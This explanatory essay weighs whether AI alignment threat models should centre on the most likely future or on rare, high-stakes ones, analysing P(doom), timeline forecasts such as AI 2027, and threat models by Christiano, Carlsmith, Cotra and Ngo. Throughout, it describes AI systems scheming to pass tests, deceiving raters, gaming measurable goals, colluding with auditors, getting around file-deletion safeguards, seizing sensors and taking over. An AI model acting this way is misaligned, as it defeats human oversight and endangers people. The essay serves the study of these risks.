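# Should AI alignment threat models describe the most likely world or the rare, worst ones?

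## What a threat model is, and what "most likely" and "rare" can mean

AI alignment is a field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In this field, a threat model is a detailed description of how the development of AI could end in catastrophe. Threat models influence how laboratories test AI systems and which research projects funders pay for. For example, a laboratory that expects an AI to deceive its testers will design different tests from one that mainly worries about terrorists asking the AI for help with a virus. Nobody can plan for every future at once, so whoever writes a threat model has to choose one to focus on. It can be the future they think most likely, or an unlikely one where more is at stake or where work done now would change more.

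### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Its example of misalignment is a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to play well but had learned the wrong goal. The definition leaves open whose intentions count, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the definitions in use are not all compatible. Scientists do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so much current research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

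The standard breakdown of a threat model comes from *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a talk by DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah. Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent). His examples show what is missing when an author supplies only one of the two.

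The old picture of AI is a utility maximizer, a machine that plans how to make some numerical score as high as possible. This picture has a clear risk model, since almost any score is easier to raise with power, resources and continued survival, which gives the machine reason to secure them. It also suggests remedies, such as building systems that optimize only mildly or that learn the right score from human behaviour. But it has no development model, and Shah's answer to how likely powerful AI is to be such a machine is a drawing of a shrug. Accounts that start from language models or from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) describe plausible routes to powerful AI but lack a risk model. They don't explain why the AI would be dangerous, so they don't identify anything to fix.

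Shah's own candidate threat model combines a development model with a risk model. In the development model, developers train neural networks on many kinds of task until the networks acquire general skills. In the risk model, the world then changes, say through a pandemic, and the AI adapts, keeping its skills and large influence, but no longer does what people want. Shah thought it more likely than not that powerful AI would come from this sort of training, but that judgement covers only the development model. The probability of the whole threat model is the probability of the development model times the probability of the risk model given that development. If the first is 60% and the second is 10%, the whole threat model has a probability of 6%, even though its development model is likely.

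The term "threat model" is older in computer security, where it has a narrower meaning, and some of that meaning survives in AI. Bengio and colleagues define threat modelling in their glossary as a process for finding a system's weaknesses and anticipating how it could cause harm. They also list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control, their term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

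A person's timelines are their beliefs about when AI able to transform or take over the world will arrive. Someone who expects it by 2030 has short timelines, and someone who expects it in 2070 has long ones. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares a story of each kind in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI makes a sudden leap and escapes. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario of the near future, each model helps build a slightly stronger and less trustworthy successor. Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic, mostly because it needs no abrupt jump.

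Scheming means that an AI pursues hidden goals of its own while pretending to be aligned, for instance by behaving well in tests so that its developers release it. Some researchers use the word more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it as covert misalignment and applies it to coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files, causing the loss of important files. Barak would not count most such cases as scheming. In July 2026 he argued that when current models fail, the failure is still related to the task, as when they take a shortcut or break an obvious rule to finish the task. Takeover stories require a model that only pretends to work on the task while it covertly pursues an unrelated long-term goal. Barak did not see current models doing that, though he could not rule it out for stronger ones.

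P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Tim Harford (2026) quotes that figure in *The problem with P(doom)*, which introduces such estimates as a way to "make up a number" when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. The complaint has some force, and the numbers are also hard to compare. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people mean literal extinction by "doom" and others include lesser disasters. Even one person's estimates can differ greatly depending on the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% on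 extinction. A usable P(doom) therefore needs a stated outcome and deadline, and it should be clear whether the estimate assumes powerful AI will be built.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people has an expected death toll of 10,000, the same as a disaster certain to kill 10,000. Arguments for attending to improbable catastrophes usually rest on this kind of calculation.

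### Modal worlds, tail worlds and defaults

The modal world is the single future that someone judges most likely, given a stated way of dividing up futures. A tail world is a future far from the centre of the distribution, usually with very high stakes. Few authors use these labels consistently. Others write "mainline", "median path" or "default scenario" for something close to the modal world.

How probable the modal world is depends on how we divide up futures. If we sort them into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", one of the two has more than half the probability, unless they tie. If we sort them by the month in which powerful AI arrives and by who builds it, the modal world may have a chance of two or three percent, which isn't likely in the everyday sense.

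"Default" often carries a condition. *Threat Models (AI)*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists a 2024 essay whose title calls misalignment and catastrophe "the default outcomes" of training powerful AI "without fundamental advances". Similarly, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes Ajeya Cotra's 2022 threat model as claiming that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to end in loss of control if nobody takes specific countermeasures. A reader can accept that claim and still have a low P(doom) because they expect developers to take the countermeasures. A default in this sense is a forecast of what happens if people do not act, so predicting what will happen also requires a claim about how people will behave.

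### Four ways for a world to be rare

A scenario can also be rare because of when it happens. Barak sets his essay in 2030 and notes that any year up to 2040 would have worked as well. For someone who shares that window, a takeover as early as 2027 or as late as 2075 is rare.

A rare world may also be one where alignment is unusually hard or unusually easy. Barak thinks that developers can make misalignment shrink as AI grows more capable, and that this takes investment and good execution more than new discoveries. On that view, a world where misalignment grows despite serious effort would be unexpectedly bad, whereas Yudkowsky would consider it normal.

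A threat model may be rare because its mechanism of failure is unusual. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He does not think the world is very likely to end this way, but he thinks there are probably a hundred other stories about as plausible, so a planner who dismissed each one as improbable might dismiss a fair amount of risk in total.

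The last distinction is severity, since someone can expect a serious AI accident and still think extinction very unlikely. Bengio and colleagues note that hypothesized loss-of-control scenarios differ in how much damage they do and how quickly. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

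Dates, difficulty and severity each fall on a scale, so each can have a middle and a tail. Mechanisms have no such order, so a "rare" mechanism is just one with a small probability, not one far from a median.

A world can be typical in some of these respects and rare in another. Barak sketches a disaster that begins with job losses, which turn the American public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack of moderate size. The US government panics and keeps new models from general release, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a brief military lead and is tempted to strike first. The date falls inside Barak's window. The AI systems misbehave now and then, but nothing in the story requires alignment to be harder than he expects, and he likens the atmosphere to the hydrogen-bomb race of the Cold War. The severity,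 a war between great powers, is far out of the ordinary. Anyone who calls this world "unlikely" would have to explain which part is, because the evidence differs from part to part. A better forecast of when powerful AI arrives, for example, would do little to settle how governments behave in a panic.

### The likeliest future and the likeliest failure

Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks it more likely than not that the years after 2030 will be very good for humanity. He also has a guess about what happens if they are not: a "hot mess", his name for a disaster with many contributing causes and no single culprit, of which the war story is one version. The two judgements do not conflict. The first is about the likeliest future. The second is about the likeliest failure, the most probable path to catastrophe on the assumption that a catastrophe happens. (Barak built the "hot mess" as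 a catch-all, which helps it to first place. The more a category takes in, the more probability it holds.)

The gap between the most likely catastrophe and the most likely world depends on P(doom). Suppose someone's P(doom) is 10%, and half of that comes from one path, such as a takeover by a scheming AI. The takeover is the most likely catastrophe, but its probability is only 5%, so a threat model built around it describes an improbable world. If P(doom) is 80% and the proportions stay the same, catastrophe is the most likely outcome, and the takeover has a probability of 40%, twice that of all the good futures combined. A threat model describing the same scenario is then a forecast rather than a description of a rare world.

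Both figures are close to what some people believe. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is near the first, though it covers only extinction within one decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote AI 2027, gave 70 to 80% in April 2025. Even at 80%, the most likely failure may not be the most likely world. If ten paths to catastrophe were equally probable, each would have an 8% chance, less than the 20% chance of a good outcome.

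A threat model by definition describes a catastrophe, so someone with a P(doom) of 10% cannot write one about the world they think most likely, because that world contains no catastrophe. When they say they plan around "the most likely threat", they can only mean the most likely way for things to go wrong. A pessimist can use the same phrase to mean the future they expect.

### Believing that things will go badly, and choosing to work on it

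Shlegeris wrote his post because he thought alignment researchers were mixing up several reasons for assuming the worst, a mistake he says he has made himself. At the end he adds a simpler division, proposed by the researcher Mary Phuong, which separates when to believe things will go badly, because they in fact will, from when to focus effort on the worlds where things go badly, whatever their probability.

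The first question is what the distribution of futures looks like. Shlegeris's example is the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to produce a deceptive AI than a reliably aligned one. If they are right, we should expect a bad result. If instead half of the systems that training might find were aligned, the chance of survival would be about half, and any further pessimism would be a mistake. The second question is where in that distribution to work. Shlegeris says that many prominent researchers have a P(doom) well under 50% and concentrate on scenarios that are worse than they expect, because they think they have more leverage there (a unit of their effort improves the outcome more). Other reasons for the same choice include the hope that a method built for the worst case will also work in milder ones.

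When a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, a researcher who believes in it has to argue that it is likely enough to take seriously. A researcher who has only chosen to work on it can agree that it is worse than we should expect and defend the choice on other grounds. Problems arise when someone is asked whether a scenario is likely and answers that it is useful to study, or when people come over the years to treat a scenario chosen for its usefulness as a prediction.

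Choosing worlds by leverage does not always lead to the worst ones, either. Shlegeris points out that, by the same reasoning, people with a P(doom) above 50% should focus on the rare worlds that turn out better than they expect.

Two researchers may thus agree on every probability and still write different threat models, because they answer Phuong's second question differently. It is also possible for one researcher to expect a takeover by a scheming AI around 2030, and another to give it one chance in twenty, and for both to write nearly the same threat model about it. The question is whether a threat model should centre on what is most likely, or on a less likely world where more is at stake or more can still change. The answer to Phuong's first question gives the most likely future or the most likely failure, and the answer to the second picks out the less likely world.

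## The most likely future: mode, median and the single detailed story

A threat model centred on the most likely world needs a description of that world. Two well-known attempts date from 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a story with specific dates that presents their "best guess" about how superhuman AI might arrive. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor aim to describe what they view as the "median outcome", in which AI changes the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people stay in control.

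In AI 2027, an American company automates its own AI research. Within about a year it goes from having AI that can do all its coding to having superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China stays close behind with a stolen model. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and aligns its AI in time, but power is left with a small group of executives and officials.

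### How AI 2027 got its date

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. When drafting began in January 2024, his median year for AGI was 2027. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

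The date stayed at 2027 anyway. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it "would be annoying to change". Lifland also said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from early 2026, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

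The authors published their longer medians, though not very prominently. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, covered the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch was 2033. In all the models behind the supplement, 2027 was still among the most likely years. Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". With waiting times, it is normal for the most likely date to also be earlier than 80% of the possibilities.

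### Mode, median and mean

A wait cannot be shorter than zero, but it can be very long, so its distribution usually has a long tail on the late side. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If the median wait is m and the standard deviation of the bell curve is σ (sigma), the mode is m·e^(−σ²) and the mean is m·e^(σ²/2).

If a forecast has a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8, its mode is 2.6 years and its mean is 6.9 years. The twelve months around the mode are more likely to contain the event than any other twelve months, but the chance is still only about 14%. There is a 21% chance that the event has happened by the mode, so a story set there is faster than 79% of the possible futures, which is almost exactly what Alexander told his readers.

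AI forecasters rarely quote the mean, because a few very late outcomes can dominate it, and if there is any chance that the event never happens, the mean wait is infinite. In practice they choose between the mode and the median. People easily confuse the two, as they did in the public discussion of AI 2027.

### The correction of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its median date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because the team had improved how it modelled the automation of AI research. The Guardian, the Independent and other outlets reported that the forecasters had postponed the end of humanity.

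The AI Futures Project answered in January 2026 with a list of errors. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input has its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulations. They also took the figures on the model's front page for Kokotajlo's, when they were Lifland's. A fair comparison sets old medians against new ones:

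| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had slipped by two or three years. The modes had moved less, and Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both him and Kokotajlo. In October 2026, after the error had been corrected, Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* still reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034, although neither figure was his median that January.

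By then the forecasts had reversed direction. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and clarified that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

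The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 story. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

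All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors want one.

The scenario's date was on the fast side of its authors' distributions in 2025 and is now close to the middle. Anyone who had tied a threat model to Kokotajlo's median would have had to change its date four times between February 2025 and April 2026. This makes it hard in practice to plan around the most likely date, because forecasts can change before tests and research programmes are ready.

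### Why a story made of likely steps runs fast

So far the forecast has been a single date. A story contains many events, and giving each event its most likely duration does not produce the most likely total duration.

Suppose a development has six consecutive steps, and the length of each follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale half a year, another curve with a long late tail. The mode is (shape − 1) × scale, so the most likely length of one step is half a year. A story that gives every step this length ends after 3 years. But if the steps are independent, their total follows a gamma distribution with shape 12 and the same scale. Its mode is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 years, and its mean is 6. The chance of finishing all six steps within 3 years is only about 2%. A step can be at most six months shorter than its most likely length, but it can be years longer, and usually at least a few of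 the six steps overrun.

This result depends heavily on the steps being independent. If one hidden factor made all six steps fast or slow together, the total would be six times the length of a single step. Its mode would be 3 years, with a 26% chance of finishing by then. AI progress probably lies between full independence and full dependence. Lifland thinks a short wait for automated coding makes a fast takeoff more likely, since both would mean progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared.

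One model in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, for example, divides the path to a superhuman coder into seven gaps, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and gives six of them lognormal distributions. For learning to handle large codebases, Lifland's median was 3 months, with an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months, which puts the mode at less than two weeks. Across the six gaps, Lifland's modes add up to about 4 months, the medians to about two years and the means to more than five and a half years. The forecasters simulated the whole distributions instead of adding up modes, but someone who wrote a story from the same beliefs, always choosing the most likely length, would allow only those 4 months for the six gaps.

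Medians do not add up either. In early 2026 Lifland's medians for automated coding and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The date of automated coding and the gap after it both have long tails, so the median for their sum, the date of AGI, is later than the sum of their medians.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the result and did it again. This method is prone to the bias, which can make the events inside a story too smooth. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median, not from the bias. Lifland said on AXRP that always writing down the most likely next event would be "a bit degenerate", because too few crazy things would happen. The team tried to correct for this, but he thought they probably did not go far enough. He also saw a drawback to going further, because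 any particular crazy event is very unlikely and including it gives critics something to attack.

### A likely story with a small probability

A story also becomes less probable as it gets longer. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. A reader could therefore be right to find each step likely and the whole scenario very unlikely.

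Any other story told in the same detail would also have a small probability, so a small number like this doesn't refute a scenario. The probability of the catastrophe depends on how many of the steps it needs. If it needs only three of the ten, the probability of those three is 34%. In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AI kills people with a biological weapon. Lifland regards that detail as replaceable, because he thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them. Showing that the weapon would fail would expose a fault in the story but barely weaken its threat model. An argument that the AIs would not be misaligned, or that nobody would hand them so much control, would weaken it far more.

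Which future is modal also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Lifland illustrates the smoothness problem with a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Over three years, the chance that nothing extraordinary happens is 33%, and any history with one such event in a named month has a probability of about 1%. The uneventful history is therefore the most likely single history, but if we group histories by their number of events, the most likely group has exactly one, at 37%. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always produce the uneventful history.

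The same thing happens with categories that matter more. AI 2027 had to give its AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalls putting perhaps 10 or 20% on the one chosen. Suppose someone gives misalignment a 60% chance. If they split that evenly among five such goals, each gets only 12%, and the aligned world, at 40%, becomes the mode. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore write opposite stories and both call theirs the most likely. AI 2027 tried to make the most likely choice on the large questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details known to be improbable.

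The most likely date also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In the lognormal example, the mode was 2.6 years because we divided time into equal years. If we instead use intervals that each end 20% later than they begin, the most likely one is around 5 years. The median is 5 years either way, so it is the safer summary of a date.

### What a median world could be

A median exists only for things that we can put in order. We can rank futures by the year in which AI automates most work, but there is no natural order for who controls AI or what goals it has. We also can't build a median world by taking the median of each variable separately, because those medians may be inconsistent with each other, as with Lifland's three years and 1.25 years.

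Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their median outcome because they consider such estimates unreliable for events of this kind, but their claim about speed is clear enough to test. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. They see signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. "Decades" is a plausible median for someone who reasons this way.

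Their other main claim, that people and organisations will stay in control, is about the mode, because they judge this kind of future to be more likely than its rivals. So the "median outcome" in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay combines a median for speed with a modal world for everything else. This is a reasonable thing to describe, but the word "median" makes it sound more like a neutral middle than it is.

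The choice between mode and median explains very little of the disagreement between the two documents. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's mode and median were a year apart, while Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking in decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, after which comparisons with earlier technologies will stop being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, and they think risks come mainly from deployment, which they expect to stay slow where mistakes are dangerous.

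The two sides also look at different adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite tools that predict sepsis or criminal behaviour, for which institutions still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine the pace, and cites a finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their hospitals. In its story, the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, which don't need anyone's permission to use their own models. The acceleration that METR reported in 2026 supports the AI Futures Project on that point, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals and factories, where the case for slow adoption was always strongest.

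Both teams describe the world they expect, but they see different dangers in it. One expects misaligned AI to take over within a few years. The other is mostly concerned about harms like those of earlier technologies, such as accidents and inequality, and about the damage that drastic policies against superintelligence might do. Advice to plan for the most likely world therefore leaves most of the dispute open, because a laboratory or funder still has to decide whose probabilities to use.

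### The case for telling the story anyway

AI 2027 acknowledges that its exact story will not come true, and calls the task of predicting the future in such detail impossible. It compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, and argues that painting the whole picture makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. For example, Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that would still turn out well if alignment needed more than two or three months of delay, but could not find one that seemed realistic. They learned something about how much luck it would take for a short delay to be enough, which a probability alone would not have shown.

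Details also let others check a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The score on one coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the prediction. By August 2026 the estimate was 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. The team also uses the comparison to make new forecasts, moving the rest of the scenario earlier or later according to the pace so far.

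Critics can use the details too. In spring 2026, a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the average hid the most important number, how much AI speeds up its own development, which was at only 17% of the predicted level. This was a good objection, but the November 2026 figures overturned it. If an essay had predicted only "rapid progress", neither side would have had anything to measure.

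Some parts of a story can't be scored like this. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had found the scenario farfetched. A year later, its author found many parallels with real events, including a model that became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and moved a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. But anyone who looks for parallels in a long text will find some, and the author admitted that there is no way to measure how many of a story's details were right.

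The main objection to detailed scenarios is that readers take them as forecasts of exactly what will happen. AI 2027 drew more attention than Lifland expected, much of it favourable. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. But Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the year more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the authors' median. The authors are partly responsible for this, because they put the year in the title and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They noted Kokotajlo's later median in a footnote from the start, but added a more prominent explanation to the foreword only in November 2025. Lifland also says that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. Adding details can make a scenario more convincing, but also makes it less likely.

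One remedy is to publish several stories. The team wrote two endings partly because it feared a single one would make it look too confident, and it offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed by the submissions. Readers of one detailed future have little to compare it with, and a second ending that branches off after the first two years does not help them imagine a different date or a slower takeoff.

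The team treats the scenario more cautiously in its tabletop exercise. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes more than 30 runs of this game, in which 8 to 14 people play out the development of AGI over four hours. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, because that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The players decide what happens next. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few games have ended in a world war. The takeover in AI 2027 happens after April 2027, in the part of the story that the team treats as one possibility among many.

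## The most likely catastrophe: what published threat models describe

AI 2027 describes one future from start to finish, as a best guess about what will happen. Most other well-known threat models assume that something goes wrong and explain how. Each could describe the most likely failure, but only some writers claim that theirs does. Others chose a story because it was simple or useful for research, and they say so only in a caveat that is easy to miss.

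### Losing control by degrees

Paul Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the popular picture of a malicious AI surprising its makers and quickly overpowering everyone is "probably not what failure will look like". He tried to give "a more realistic picture" in two stories, one of slow decline and one of sudden collapse.

Christiano calls the slow decline "going out with a whimper". It starts because we can measure some goals but not others. A police force can train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, because reports can be counted, but actual prevention is much harder to measure. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it makes us far better at reaching measurable goals than other goals. For a while, people notice when improving a score no longer serves its purpose, and they correct the score. As the systems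 grow more complicated, making these corrections also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand the task over to machine learning, which again needs a score. Companies end up profiting through manipulation and theft, and the police create a false sense of security and hide their failures. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

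He deliberately left out wars and sudden leaps in AI. In the discussion under the post, he explained that a story close to business as usual lets people separate objections to the claim that there is any risk at all from objections to the factors that would make it worse.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process they called gradual disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument. Economies, states and cultures have always needed human labour, thought and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, since workers can stop working, customers can buy elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in each of these roles, those checks may weaken, even if no AI deceives anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, but this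 claim leaves open how likely that outcome is.

Christiano returned to the theme in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" alignment is the problem of giving an AI the right goal, as opposed to making sure it learns that goal. In this story, AI systems run factories, investment and weapons design, and people can soon judge them only by results. The early failures are easy to understand. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look good. After each failure, people add sensors and audits and penalize systems for anything that later turns out to be fraud.

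This works for a long time and produces an enormous system for making sure that nobody ever receives a report of trouble. Eventually, machines build and run that system. Then it fails without the failure showing up in any report. Machines seize the sensors and data centres, permanently replace the data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano set this story in a world he considers unlikely. He says in the first paragraph that alignment is harder in it than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, perhaps at the "10-20th percentile on each of those axes". If the three were independent, a world at least this unusual in all three respects would have a probability between 0.1% and 0.8%. They aren't independent, because hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely, so the true figure could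 be higher or lower. He also thought the story's three-year transition was a bit fast. In later discussion he said that one of its least realistic parts was that all the machines pursue natural extensions of what people trained them to do. He wrote it this way partly because he cares about outer alignment in particular, and because a story without secret goals is simpler.

### AIs that seek power

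Christiano's other story from 2019, "going out with a bang", is about AIs that seek influence. Training searches through many possible systems for one that scores well, and some of those systems may seek influence. While such a system is weak, it gains the most influence by doing what its trainers want, so it scores as well as an honest one and training keeps it. Society comes to depend on systems like this so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system gains more from controlling the aftermath of a collapse than from behaving well. The first serious shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, sets off failures that spread from system to system, and afterwards people cannot get rid of the AIs responsible.

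Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He called the dangers in his two stories the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. He was describing the failure he thought most likely under that condition. He also wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

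In an interview with AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation, averaged over the worlds where alignment succeeds and those where it fails. He also thought the worst kind of failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so he must have thought catastrophe less likely than not.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned the worry about power-seeking into a chain of premises. In Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the following happens by 2070:

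1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it would gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such AI.
3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that sometimes does but still looks attractive to release.
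4. Some of the released systems seek power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. Carlsmith originally arrived at about 5%. He gave the first premise 65%, which leaves a joint probability of about 8% for the other five, roughly what five premises at 60% each would produce. His first estimate therefore made catastrophe improbable, even though his is one of the most careful arguments for taking it seriously. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

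Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes that follow this chain, which he notes is "not the only version" of the worry. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by a group at DeepMind, reports that he treated the 5% as a lower bound, because a scenario can break one of the premises and still end badly. The group also suspected that multiplying the premises' probabilities tends to make the estimate too low, because people are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%. Six premises at 99% each have a joint probability of 94%, but someone who cautiously gives each one 90% gets 53%.

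The DeepMind group judged each threat model by how much it helped them choose research projects. It criticized Carlsmith for not explaining how the dangerous systems would come to exist, which makes it hard to derive concrete research questions from his argument. It counted the argument's breadth as a strength, because many other threat models fit inside it, but added that this could also be a weakness. A broader threat model is more probable because it covers more possible futures, but it gives researchers fewer specifics to investigate.

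Ajeya Cotra's 2022 threat model is narrow. It follows a single AI called Alex, which a company trains on many different tasks while people rate the results. Alex becomes a good planner, works out that it is a model in training, and learns how its raters think, so it can sometimes get a better rating by deceiving them. Later, many copies of Alex do scientific research and human control weakens. Taking over is then a good strategy for almost any goal Alex might have, because it removes the people who could interfere. Cotra assumes that companies race, that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that developers take only the most obvious precautions. The DeepMind group called these assumptions "pessimistic (but not implausible)" and thought she had made a strong case for risk if they hold.

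Richard Ngo, whose work the group also reviewed, explains where an AI's bad goals might come from. Training on many tasks reinforces whatever helps on most of them. That includes honesty and obedience, but also cheats, such as sounding persuasive, and generally useful strategies, such as acquiring resources. People can train the cheating away as long as they can check the work. Once the AI understands how they check, its cheating goes unnoticed and training reinforces it. The group liked how concrete this was but saw no clear reason why these phases should come in Ngo's order.

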